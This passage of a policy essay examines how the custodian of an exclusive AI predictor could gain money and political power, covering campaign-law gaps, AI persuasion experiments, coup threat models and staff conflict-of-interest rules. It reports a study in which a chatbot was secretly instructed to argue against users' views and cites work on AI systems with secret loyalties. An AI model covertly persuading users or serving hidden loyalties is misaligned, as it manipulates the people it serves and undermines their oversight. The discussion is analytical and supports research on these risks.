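The ban depends on the purpose of the help. If the head of the custodian gives the senator the same forecast while she is deciding how to vote on a health bill, he can say he was informing a legislator, which is lobbying. Lobbyists may have to register and report their spending, but the law doesn't limit how much they tell a member of Congress. The gift rules of both chambers also exempt informational materials, so a written forecast worth $200,000 is probably allowed, although an expensive dinner isn't. Giving her the forecast in exchange for her vote would be bribery, but a vague expectation of future goodwill is much harder to prosecute.

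Independent groups are another way around the ban. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court held that corporations may spend as much as they like on elections if they act independently of the candidates. A lower court extended this to groups known as super PACs, which can accept unlimited contributions from corporations. The custodian could therefore give a super PAC free forecasts of which voters in each state would respond to which advertisements. The super PAC would have to report the gift, and it couldn't coordinate its advertising with the candidate.

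An employee can also volunteer for a campaign in her own time. FEC rules let her occasionally use her employer's facilities for this, and treat up to an hour a week as acceptable. The FEC wrote the rules with telephones and photocopiers in mind, but in an hour she could ask a predictor thousands of questions. However, the rules don't clearly allow her to give away answers that her employer could sell.

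A government that runs the predictor itself faces different limits. The Hatch Act bars most federal employees from using their positions to affect elections, but it exempts the president and vice president. The US government already gets early access to some AI models. Under a voluntary framework set up by an executive order of 2 June 2026, AI companies give it up to 30 days of access before release, according to Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*. A classified process determines which models qualify, and the government won't publish the rules for carrying out the order. Testing dangerous models before release is a good reason for early access, but outsiders can't check whether officials use that access for anything else.

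Enforcement is also weak where the law does apply. No party may hold more than three of the FEC's six seats, and the commission needs four votes to open an investigation. It would also have to learn about a private conversation that neither side has any reason to report.

### How well AI persuades people

A campaign could also use a scientific predictor to change voters' minds, by having it choose the arguments a chatbot makes to them. Two large experiments from 2026 tested how persuasive chatbots are, and their results at first seem to conflict.

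*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes.

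The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved people by 8.3 points compared with the control group. The AI systems beat them by 4.6 points and beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

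The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human writing speed and message length, the system made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. A custodian's accuracy may therefore not help it win arguments, although an official who has seen its forecasts come true may trust it more than strangers in an experiment would.

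When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion on people who had not been asked to discuss politics. They built a chatbot for everyday use and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks later, those users' attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. In a ballot on the policy, these effects would have shifted the vote by about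 1 and 21 percentage points, though the 1-point estimate is also compatible with no effect.

The hidden instruction had few chances to influence users. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw an argument about it, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss the economy. Users who did see one didn't change their views much either, perhaps because a passing mention is less persuasive than a long discussion. Treated users were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

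The results are compatible, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of a persuasive conversation that had already started, while Velez and colleagues also measured how often one starts. The second experiment is the better guide to elections, but even a small effect could decide a close race. If 30% of voters used a chatbot that shifted 1 point of its users' support from one candidate to the other, the gap between them would change by 0.6 points. Joe Biden won both Georgia and Arizona by less than that in 2020. But Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which they thought opinions would move easily, and they would expect smaller effects in a prominent election. They also point out that independent auditors could detect hidden persuasion by checking a chatbot's answers.

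Auditors can't check a private briefing. An official who asks for one has already agreed to the long, detailed exchange in which AI systems did best, and a few officials can matter more than thousands of voters. The custodian could mislead the official without lying, by asking the predictor about twenty effects of a bill and showing only the six forecasts that favour its own position.

Hackenburg and colleagues also describe how AI suppliers can gain influence without helping either side directly. If rival campaigns all rely on the same few AI systems, the suppliers can affect the outcome by deciding which positions their models will produce arguments for.

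### The argument from enrichment to power

The fear that private gains could lead to concentrated power depends on four premises:

1. Exclusive foresight keeps earning more than the market, even on a very large fortune.
2. The holder can use the gains to keep the predictor exclusive.
3. Rivals don't build anything as good in the meantime.
4. Great wealth gives its owner political control.

Several writers warn of a similar outcome, but they don't all think wealth would be the cause. In slides published by the European Systemic Risk Board, Bengio wrote that if AI speeds up AI research, one company and country could use it to dominate the world, "first economically". His scenario is the closest to the argument above, but it involves AI at or above human level in general, which is far more than a system that answers scientific questions.

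Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, lists three kinds of catastrophic risk from transformative AI: concentration of power among strong actors, destruction by weak actors, and loss of control to rogue AI. He argues that societies need to manage such AI as a global public good. This argument doesn't depend on any claim about investment returns, and it conflicts with letting one custodian use the AI for private gain.

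Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, that AI could let a small group seize power by doing work that has always required the cooperation of soldiers and officials. They identify three risk factors: AI systems loyal to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to abilities such as weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattack. Someone with sole access to those abilities could gain power without getting rich first.

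A scientific predictor can't command troops or replace civil servants, and a disinterested one has no loyalties. But it could help its holder plan how to gain power by estimating how generals, judges or crowds would react to each step. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* uses the term "asymmetric software access" for cases where only one or a few actors can use the most advanced systems.

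### How quickly a fortune could grow

Suppose the holder starts with a share s₀ of the world's wealth and earns an excess return g, meaning that her wealth grows faster than everyone else's by g a year, continuously compounded. Her wealth divided by everyone else's then grows by a factor of e^(gt) over t years. If s is her share at the end,

s / (1 − s) = e^(gt) × s₀ / (1 − s₀).

A holder who starts with 0.1% therefore reaches 10% after

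t = (1/g) × ln[(0.1/0.9) / (0.001/0.999)] ≈ 4.71/g years.

With an excess return of 20% a year, this takes about 23.5 years. At 100% a year it takes about 4.7 years.

A high rate of return becomes harder to sustain as the holder's fortune grows. The world's wealth is roughly $500 trillion, so 0.1% of it is $500 billion. An excess return of 20% on that is about $100 billion a year, the expected profit from more than 8,000 drug-trial trades in Kyle's model. Once the holder owns 10% of the world's wealth, the same rate requires about $10 trillion a year. The Medallion fund gained 76% in 2018 on assets of about $10 billion, but the same profit would have added only 1.5% to a fortune of $500 billion.

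The model can include excess returns that shrink as the holder's share of world wealth grows, as they do in the last two rows of the table. In every row, she again starts with 0.1% of world wealth.

| Excess return as the holder's share grows | Years to reach 10%, starting at 20% a year | Years to reach 10%, starting at 100% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 23.5 | 4.7 |
| Halves each time her share quadruples | 94 | 19 |
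| Halves each time her share doubles | 522 | 104 |

The last row describes a trader whose profit stays about the same however much money she has, apart from general economic growth. Medallion, which seems to pay out most of its profits, looks more like this trader than the one in the first row. The model also leaves out taxes and the holder's own spending.

Discoveries could escape this limit, because a cheap new battery creates wealth instead of only transferring it from other traders. But inventors usually keep little of that wealth. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured only about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations, and that most of the rest went to consumers. An exclusive predictor might raise that share by letting one owner patent whole fields. The first premise is the weakest of the four if the holder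 only trades, but it is more plausible if she also controls many new products.

### Can rivals catch up?

Money can help preserve exclusivity. The holder could buy more computing power than her competitors, pay staff enough to stay, buy promising startups and lobby against laws that would make her share access. She could even use the predictor to identify which competitors are most likely to catch up. Renaissance has kept Medallion's methods secret for more than thirty years, partly by paying its staff well.

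But competitors have money too, and visible profits attract more competitors. Staff can leave, especially in California, and competition authorities can block takeovers. Selling access to the predictor would bring in revenue, but the holder would then share her advantage with her customers.

The gap between leading AI models and those anyone can download is one measure of how fast others catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares scores on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that a publicly available proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

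Other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. The lag also depends on the skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models' ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous of these abilities.

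A three-month lead is too short for anyone to gain control of the world through compound growth. Over 93 days, even an excess return of 100% a year would raise the holder's share of wealth only from 0.1% to about 0.13%. But if her predictor keeps improving and others always remain a quarter behind, she can keep earning from her lead, although her profits may fall as everyone's forecasts become good enough to correct the most obvious mispricing. Patents also make a short lead more valuable, since someone who files three months before a competitor may control the invention for twenty years.

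The comparison of public models is also weak evidence about private ones. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. If a company held back its best model for seven months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and open-weight models took another three months to match it, the real lag would be ten months. If a company never released its best model, outsiders would have no release date to measure from.

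A scientific predictor might also be harder to copy than a general-purpose model if it relied on private experimental data. But an outsider doesn't have to match the whole predictor to compete with it. A drug company with a good model of one disease could remove the custodian's advantage in trials for that disease.

### Does wealth become political control?

The closest analogue is Renaissance Technologies, whose owners made their fortunes from a private predictor and spent part of the money on politics. Robert Mercer, its former co-chief executive, and James Simons, its founder, each gave more than $20 million in the 2016 election cycle, Mercer to support Republicans and Simons to support Democrats. Mercer also invested in Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that claimed it could predict voters' personalities from their Facebook data. Britain's Information Commissioner later found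 that the consultancy had mostly used standard methods and that some of its staff had doubted its claims.

Their money bought influence, but some of it went to opposing sides. An exclusive predictor that makes several people rich may not concentrate power if they disagree about politics. That risk is greater if one founder controls both the predictor and the profits.

Large political spending doesn't reliably win elections. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion of his own money on the 2020 Democratic presidential primary and won only the contest in American Samoa. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024 and then helped lead the new administration's effort to cut the federal government. A few months later, Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million on a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, and their candidate lost by about ten points.

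Money may have more effect on policy than on elections. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, examined 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States. It found that the preferences of affluent people substantially influenced the outcome, while those of average citizens had almost no influence once the study accounted for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups. Critics replied that the rich and the middle class agree on most policies, so average citizens still often get what they want. The study also measured the influence of affluent people as a group, not of one extremely rich person.

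Wealth is least useful against a government willing to take it away. In 2003 the Russian authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man, who had been funding opposition parties. He spent ten years in prison, and a state company acquired most of his oil business. A custodian with 10% of the world's wealth would depend even more on governments to enforce its property rights, and would be an obvious target for taxes, antitrust cases or nationalisation.

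Stanger offers the East India Company as a historical example on the other side. Before the British state took over, the privately owned company taxed millions of people, ran their courts and kept its own armies. But it also had a royal charter, and it gained territory where existing governments were too weak to stop it. Its history suggests that a rich company gains political control when it takes over functions of government, not simply by getting richer. A predictor's custodian might begin to do this if ministries came to rely on its forecasts to set interest rates or prepare for epidemics. It could then threaten to withdraw the forecasts, even if it had made little money.

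The argument also requires all four premises to be true. For illustration, if each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. At 50% each, it is about 6%. A low probability wouldn't rule out other ways of gaining power, such as the exclusive planning and persuasion capabilities that worry Davidson and his co-authors.

### The danger of giving everyone access

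Letting everyone use the predictor could prevent one holder from gaining too much power, but a predictor that can estimate which drug will work may also be able to estimate which change would make a virus spread faster. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said that models with open weights help to share power and speed up safety research, but that once such models have dangerous abilities, nobody can stop bad actors from using them. Users can remove the safeguards, which for a scientific predictor would mean running it without the deployment layer that checks whether an answer is likely to cause harm.

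Keeping the predictor exclusive lets its holder exploit everyone else, but publishing it could help a small group cause a catastrophe. Which danger is worse depends partly on what the predictor can do. A system that forecasts only share prices and drug trials would be fairly safe to share, but one that can design pathogens would not, no matter how much its custodian might profit from exclusive access.

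There are options between giving one group sole access and giving everyone full access. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI projects share their most powerful capabilities with several independent parties. Stanger proposes letting everyone use an AI system's less dangerous abilities, but requiring people to prove their identity and location to use the most dangerous ones. Such arrangements could prevent one group from having the only good forecasts without giving anonymous strangers a tool for designing weapons.

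Someone still has to decide who gets access. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its most capable model to the public and offered it to about 50 vetted partners. Stanger accepts that this may have been the responsible choice, but objects that a single company made it without public deliberation. If a custodian's leaders choose the approved users themselves, they can reward political allies with access, exclude opponents, and cite safety as the reason.

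## Conflict-of-interest rules for leaders and staff

Insider-trading law mostly applies after a trade, and prosecutors have to prove what the trader knew and whom she deceived. Conflict-of-interest rules require less proof. If a custodian bans its staff from owning drug shares, it only has to show that an employee owned some, regardless of what she asked the predictor. But such rules also restrict honest people, who are probably most of the staff.

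### How each rule works

The simplest rule is a list of investments employees may not hold. A compliance officer writes the list, and employees must declare what they own and sell anything on it. The FDA bans many of its employees, and their spouses and young children, from holding shares in companies that depend heavily on products it regulates. But Liang, the FDA chemist who traded ahead of drug approvals, used other people's accounts and left the trades off his forms. Someone therefore has to compare the declarations with brokers' records, and even that may miss a friend's account.

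Many financial firms also require employees to get approval before each personal trade. The employee names the security and the amount, and a compliance officer checks the request against confidential information the firm currently holds and records the decision. SEC rules require certain staff at investment advisers to report their trades every quarter and get approval before buying into a private company. Someone who breaks such a rule may have to reverse the trade, give up the profit or leave the firm.

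A minimum holding period makes employees keep what they buy for a month or a year. It stops rapid trading but does little to stop insiders from profiting from foreknowledge of a lasting change. If the predictor forecasts that a company's trial will probably succeed, an insider can buy shares at $40, wait out the year and sell at $70. Requiring advance notice of trades works better if the notice period is longer than the predictor's lead time. If employees must announce trades 45 days ahead and the trial ends in 60 days, an insider can still trade 15 days before it ends.

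Divestment means selling the asset, which ends the conflict but may bring a tax bill or a poor price. In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what the trust holds. The owner still knows what she put in, so under US rules for officials, an asset remains a conflict until the trustee reports that it has been sold or is worth less than $1,000. A founder who puts a fifth of a startup into a blind trust still knows she has a stake in that company and could favour it, and the trustee may not find a buyer for years.

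Recusal lets a person keep her holdings but removes her from decisions that could affect them. An ethics officer lists the matters she must avoid and assigns them to somebody else. At a custodian of the predictor, recusal has to start before the first query, because a director who recuses herself after reading the forecast still knows the answer. Recusal should also bar her from suggesting deals, which Altman's recusals from OpenAI's dealings with Helion apparently did not do.

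Limits on outside work require leaders and staff to get permission before they consult, join a board or found a company, and the ethics office records the client, the subject and the fee. Waiting periods apply after someone leaves. Senior US officials, for example, generally may not lobby their old agency for a year. A custodian could keep a departing scientist on full pay for six months without access to the predictor, so that most of her foreknowledge becomes outdated. It could also have her promise not to trade individual shares during that time. California's ban on non-compete agreements probably wouldn't prevent such a promise, since it restricts her investments and not her work.

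### The ban on industry consulting at the NIH

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, relaxed its limits on outside income in 1995. In December 2003 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that senior NIH scientists were consulting for drug companies, in many cases with the agency's approval. A congressional committee then asked the companies which NIH scientists they had paid. Their lists included scientists whose deals did not appear in the agency's records. The NIH reviewed 81 of these scientists and concluded in 2005 that 44 had broken its rules, for example by not asking permission or not reporting income.

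In February 2005 the NIH banned all its employees from consulting for drug, biotech and medical device companies, paid or unpaid. The first version of the rule also required thousands of them to sell all their shares in such companies. James Battey, who ran the institute for research on hearing, said he would have to leave because of shares in a family trust. After protests, the final rule that August kept the consulting ban but eased the limits on shares, and Battey stayed. About 200 senior officials could keep up to $15,000 in any one affected company, including shares held by their spouses and young children. With approval, employees could still earn outside income from teaching, writing and treating patients.

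In a survey the NIH released in 2006, nearly 40% of its laboratory scientists said they were looking for other jobs or considering it because of the conflict-of-interest rules. *Tightening Conflict-of-Interest Policies* (2010), a later survey by Zinner and colleagues, found that the share of NIH scientists with industry relationships had fallen from about half to about a third, mainly because fewer were consulting. Roughly four in five respondents thought the rules were too restrictive.

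The second survey suggests that the ban worked as intended. The evidence on recruitment is weaker, because people who say they might leave often stay, and neither survey reached the scientists who never applied. An AI custodian might find recruitment harder than the NIH did, since its staff could earn far more elsewhere. But the NIH banned harmless consulting along with the abuses, and a custodian could instead let staff advise companies on subjects they have never asked the predictor about.

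### Recusal backed by prosecution

Trey Sunderland, an Alzheimer's researcher at the NIH, took about $285,000 in unapproved consulting fees from Pfizer while his laboratory supplied the company with spinal fluid samples. In December 2006 he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour under 18 U.S.C. 208, the main federal conflict-of-interest statute. The judge gave him two years' probation and 400 hours of community service, and he forfeited $300,000.

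Section 208 applies when an official takes part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter, such as a contract or an application, while knowing of a financial interest in it. OpenJurist's *18 USC 208* lists recommendations, advice and investigation, as well as decisions, among the ways to take part. The interest may belong to the official's spouse, minor child, business partner or prospective employer. A government scientist who owned $50,000 of shares in a drug company would commit a crime under the section by using the predictor to advise on approval of the company's drug, even if her advice was sound and she never sold a share.

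She can comply by selling the shares, recusing herself or obtaining a waiver. For a waiver, according to PolicyRisk's *§208 Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, she must fully disclose the interest and get written permission in advance from the official who appointed her. Federal regulations also exempt diversified funds and small holdings. A violation can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it is wilful.

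Prosecutors rarely use the statute. TRAC, a research group that compiles federal court data, reports two prosecutions in fiscal year 2026 in *Sec. 208. Acts affecting a personal financial interest*. There may be so few because the threat of prison makes officials ask for advice early, or because few violations come to light. Sunderland's violation became known because Congress obtained records from drug companies.

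The statute would probably not cover an engineer who queries the predictor one evening and sells shares short the next morning, because she had no financial interest when she made the query. It also exempts the president and vice president. It doesn't apply to private custodians, though they could copy its rules into employment contracts, with dismissal and repayment as the penalties instead of prison.

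### The Federal Reserve's trading rules

Section 208 covers officials of the regional Federal Reserve banks, but it did not prevent a scandal over their trading. During 2020, while the Fed was buying trillions of dollars of bonds to support the economy, Robert Kaplan, president of the Dallas Fed, made several trades of more than $1 million each in companies such as Apple and Amazon. Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, made smaller trades in property investment trusts while warning publicly about commercial property. Both announced in September 2021 that they would leave, though Rosengren cited poor health.

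Richard Clarida, the Fed's vice chair, moved between $1 million and $5 million from a bond fund into share funds on 27 February 2020. The next day the chair, Jerome Powell, announced that the Fed stood ready to support the economy. A corrected form later showed that Clarida had sold one of those share funds three days before he bought it back. He resigned in January 2022.

The Fed's inspector general did not find that any of the three had broken the law or traded on confidential information, but his 2024 report on Kaplan and Rosengren concluded that their trading had created the appearance of a conflict of interest. The old rules had relied mainly on officials' own judgement and on short blackout periods around policy meetings.

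The Fed adopted new rules in February 2022. Senior officials may no longer buy individual shares or funds that cover a single industry, and may not hold individual bonds or cryptocurrencies. They must get approval for each trade, give 45 days' notice that they can't withdraw, and keep what they buy for at least a year. They may not trade during periods of serious market stress. The rules also cover their spouses and minor children.

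Two later cases exposed gaps in the checking. Raphael Bostic, president of the Atlanta Fed, disclosed in October 2022 that his outside investment managers had traded during blackout periods. The inspector general counted 154 such trades between 2018 and 2023, most before the new rules took effect, and found no evidence that Bostic had used confidential information. Adriana Kugler, a Fed governor, resigned in August 2025, and disclosures released that November listed trades in individual shares during 2024, some in blackout periods. She had earlier said her husband made some trades without her knowledge.

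Kugler's forms revealed trades that an approval system should have blocked. A system that relies on officials to ask for approval can't stop a trade that nobody mentions, but a direct feed from every household brokerage account would at least show it within a day or so. The Fed can also plan blackout periods around its policy meetings because it knows their dates in advance. A predictor's custodian lacks this advantage because the predictor can produce market-moving information at any time.

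### Rules at AI companies and other large employers

Few employers had rules about prediction markets at the start of 2026. Semafor asked more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and hedge funds, and few had explicit rules (*Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets*, 2026). The law firm Goodwin reviewed hundreds of policies filed by listed companies and found only one that mentioned prediction markets (*Year Two of Filing Insider Trading Policies*, 2026). OpenAI, an early exception, had updated its policy to clearly cover bets on these markets before it dismissed an employee for making them.

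Prosecutors charged Google engineer Michele Spagnuolo in May, Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026) reports. Google then said that it had put him on leave and that betting on confidential information was "a serious breach of our policies." It added that he had used a tool available to all employees. If a custodian gave all its employees access to its predictor, any rule for people with access would have to cover the entire staff.

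Anthropic was considering making all employees sell their shares through preset plans once it went public, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO*. It was listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*. Under a preset plan, an employee fixes her sales in advance, and SEC rules make most employees wait 30 days before the first one. Goodwin found that companies almost never require even their directors to use these plans, so a rule for all employees would be unusually strict. It would stop an engineer from selling Anthropic shares the night before bad news, but she could still short a drug company because the rule would cover only Anthropic's own shares.

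Policies on other companies' shares are more common. Goodwin found that 92% of large technology companies ban trading in any public company while holding material nonpublic information about it. Among large life-sciences companies, 47% do, while 37% limit the ban to business partners and similar companies. An explicit rule against shadow trading, the practice at issue in the Panuwat case, exists at 31% of technology companies.

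Apple's new policy, filed on 3 November 2026, is a better model for a custodian. *Apple Bans Staff Using Secrets On Prediction Markets* (Mullan, 2026) reports that employees may not use confidential information about Apple or any other company to bet on prediction markets, even if the bet is legal. The policy covers directors, contractors, family members who live with them and entities whose trading they direct. Penalties can include dismissal and repayment of share awards. But employees may still bet without using confidential information, so Apple has to determine whether each suspicious bet relied on it.

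Banks have gone further by restricting whole categories of bets. At least half of the US banks large enough that their failure could endanger the financial system limit their employees' personal trades on prediction markets (Haque, 2026, *Could a prediction market bet get you fired by your bank?*). The Standard's *Wall Street banks rule on staff betting on prediction markets* describes one policy that exempts sports and entertainment. Employees who violate it may lose their gains or, after repeated violations, their jobs. The exemption makes sense for a bank, which seldom has confidential information about celebrities, but it might have allowed the bets in the Google case. A general predictor could give its staff an unfair advantage in any category, so none is similarly safe to exempt.

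The exchanges can help with enforcement. In June 2026 Kalshi announced that it would require employment details for some bets (Washenko, 2026, *Kalshi will require employment info for some bets*). Jack Such of Kalshi said in *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that someone who wins far more often than they should is easy to spot statistically. Statistical checks would catch a greedy insider more easily than a careful one.

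### When the predictor can answer questions about any company

The NIH could name the industries its scientists had to avoid, and a bank can list its clients. A custodian can't write such a list in advance, because its staff can ask the predictor about companies in any industry, from drugs to copper mining. It could ban staff from owning individual shares, or build each employee's list from the questions she asks.

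Everyone with access, along with their households, would sell individual shares and buy only index funds that hold hundreds of companies. The compliance officer wouldn't need to know what anyone had asked the predictor. If the drug company made up 0.01% of an index, a fall in its share price from $40 to $16 would lower the index by 0.006%, or $60 on a $1 million investment, which is too little to tempt anyone.

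The rule fails when the event being forecast affects the whole market. An accurate forecast of the pandemic in early 2020 would have been valuable to the owner of an index fund, since American shares fell by about a third in five weeks. Clarida's controversial trade was also in broad funds. A custodian could address this by requiring fixed monthly purchases and long notice of any sale, but would also need to ban event contracts, options and short selling separately.

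A larger problem is that AI company employees often receive much of their pay in their employer's shares, and founders may own parts of many startups. They can't quickly exchange these holdings for an index fund, but if the custodian exempts them, its rules won't cover the holdings that matter most.

If trading blocks were linked to queries, the custodian would log each query, identify the companies and event contracts that the answer might affect, and stop the person who asked from trading them until the information became public or a set period ended. An employee who asked about a drug trial couldn't trade shares in the drug's maker or its competitors, or any contract on the trial's result, but an employee who had asked only about batteries could.

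Finding the affected companies is the hard step. A question about one protein may be relevant to a dozen drugs, and the employee may see a connection that the software misses. The custodian could use the predictor to calculate how much each answer changes its probability of a large move in each share price, then block trading in every share for which the change exceeds a threshold. This would resemble the guardrail in Bengio and colleagues' design and would have the same weakness, since whoever sets the threshold can raise it.

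A block also applies only to the person who asked, but a colleague might hear the answer at lunch, or a director might read it in a summary. The software could extend the block to everyone who opens a document containing the answer, but not to everyone who overhears it. And a block cannot stop an employee from keeping shares she had planned to sell after she learns from the predictor that the company's drug will succeed. No brokerage record will show that she changed her mind. An index-fund rule prevents this because she would not own shares in individual companies.

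Employees may also avoid useful questions to protect their freedom to trade. A scientist who wants to sell shares in a drug company to buy a house might put off asking the predictor about that company's drug, even if the answer would help patients. Refusing a trade can also reveal information, since an employee who isn't allowed to buy a small biotech company's shares may guess that one of the predictor's recent answers concerned it.

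For heavy users, the two approaches end up almost the same. Take someone who asks 20 questions each working day, each bearing on three companies picked at random from 4,000 listed ones. After *n* questions, the share of companies still open to her is about

(1 − 1/4,000)^(3*n*).

If trading blocks last 60 working days, a researcher who uses the predictor all day can't trade shares in about 59% of the companies at any one time. If they last a year, she can't trade about 98%. Real questions cluster in a few fields, so the true figures would be lower, but she might as well own index funds.

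A rule that limits investments to index funds suits leaders, engineers who maintain the system and anyone else with broad access. Occasional users, such as a visiting chemist who asks about one family of molecules, are better suited to a rule that blocks trades related to their queries. A custodian that keeps the group with broad access small will have less trouble recruiting and fewer accounts to check.

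### Which rules catch which kinds of self-dealing

| Rule | Trading | Betting | Patents | Startups | Political favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden holdings | Listed companies only | Only if it names event contracts | No | Only if it names private companies | No |
| Approval before each trade | Yes, if the approver can see queries | Yes, if staff report their betting accounts | No | New investments only | No |
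| Minimum holding period | Quick trades only | Hardly at all | No | No | No |
| Blind trust | Yes, once the trustee has sold the original assets | No | No | Weakly, because the owner knows what she put in | No |
| Index funds only | Yes, except on market-wide news | Only with a separate ban | No | Yes, if it covers existing stakes | No |
| Recusal | No | No | Licensing decisions | Partnership decisions | Decisions about access |
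| Limits on outside work | No | No | Inventions made for outside clients | Founding, advising or joining a board | Campaign work |
| Waiting period after leaving | Yes, if it covers personal trades | Yes, if it covers bets | Delays filing | Delays founding | Delays a move into politics |
| Query-linked block | Yes, for the person who asked | Yes, if it covers event contracts | No | New investments only | No |

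Rules on investments do almost nothing to stop leaders and staff from patenting inventions for themselves. Preventing that depends more on contracts that assign inventions to the custodian. Political favours are even harder to prevent, because there is no trade to block. A rule that leaders may discuss unpublished forecasts with officials only in writing, with a copy to the ethics officer, would at least make a private briefing over dinner a violation.

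### When the leader controls the approver

Nearly every rule in the table depends on someone being able to refuse approval. If a founder can dismiss the compliance officer or set her pay, she will find it easier to block an engineer's $5,000 trade than the founder's $10 million investment. The rules then restrict junior staff but not the person with the most to gain. An approver who has nothing to fear may still approve deals that should be refused. Under its old system, the NIH approved many of the consulting deals that later embarrassed it, because it regarded them as normal.

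Approval from a captured officer can be worse than having no approval process. The misappropriation theory doesn't cover authorised trades, so a founder's short sale that would probably be a crime without approval could become lawful if an obedient board approves it.

Section 208 partly avoids this by giving the power to grant waivers to the official who made the appointment, who is usually more senior. The Fed had a similar safeguard in Kugler's case, when Powell reportedly refused her request for a waiver over holdings that broke the rules. This safeguard doesn't work for the person at the top, who has no superior to refuse a waiver.

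At a custodian, an outside body would have to fill that role. Governments that fund a predictor, as Canada and Germany are funding LawZero's, could require, as a condition of funding, that they appoint the officer who rules on directors' requests and that only they can remove her. She would need direct access to brokerage records and the query log, since a leader could otherwise influence her rulings by controlling what she sees. An index-fund rule with no waivers gives her less to decide, so a leader gains less by pressuring her.

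## Disclosing queries, outputs and holdings

An outside officer ruling on a director's request has to know what the director asked the predictor, what it predicted and what the director owns. Records of all three would also help auditors, investors and journalists, but anyone who sees them too early could profit from them.

| Record | Who should see it, and when | What it makes harder | What it misses |
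|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | An outside auditor the same day, and the public after the event | Secret trades and bets, false claims of inventorship, private briefings for politicians | Answers that someone passes on in conversation |
| Outputs | Everyone at the same moment, as soon as publication is safe | Trades, bets and patent filings after the release | Whatever insiders do before the release |
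| Holdings | A compliance officer the same day, and the public within days if they belong to leaders | Deals that favour a leader's own investments | Friends' accounts and trades nobody reports |

A custodian shouldn't publish its queries immediately. A question about the drug trial would show traders what the custodian was investigating, and a question from a drug company might contain confidential results. Outputs are different because an insider profits from an answer only while others don't have it. Publishing the 10% forecast to everyone at once would end the insider's advantage, and publishing a list of promising compounds could stop her from patenting them. Disclosing holdings matters most for startups. A director who owns a fifth of one may never place a trade, but a public register would reveal her stake before the custodian gave the startup access.

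### The cotton leak

Governments have released sensitive figures to everyone at once for more than a century. In the early 1900s, three officials at the US Department of Agriculture settled the figures for each cotton report shortly before publishing it at noon. One of them, Edwin Holmes, had a partner, the New York cotton trader Louis Van Riper. AgriNews (2024), drawing on a department history, reports that once the three had agreed on the figures, Holmes would leave the building and tell Van Riper, who traded before the announcement.

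Rumours spread, and the bureau's chief, John Hyde, ordered all three to stay in the work area until the release. Holmes then began signalling with a window blind. He and Van Riper estimated the figure in advance. If the official figure was close to their estimate, Holmes raised the blind to the middle of the window. Otherwise, he moved it up or down on an agreed scale.

On 2 June 1905, after Holmes had sent his signal, another official asked for a second look at the figures, and the officials revised them. Van Riper, who had traded on the old figures, complained in a telegram that the department had released a "fraudulent" report. In explaining why, he revealed that he had known the figures beforehand. Hyde's rule had not stopped the leak, which was discovered only by luck.

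The agriculture secretary called Holmes a "scoundrel" in a *Letter from James Wilson to Theodore Roosevelt* (1905). Prosecutors charged a speculator named Haas with promising Holmes a share of his profits in return for early figures and a false report. Haas argued that the government had lost nothing of value. In *United States v. Haas* (1908), Judge Hough let the case go ahead because the alleged scheme deprived the department of proper service, whether or not the department lost money. That reasoning might help prosecutors if someone leaked a government predictor's forecasts, which courts may not regard as property.

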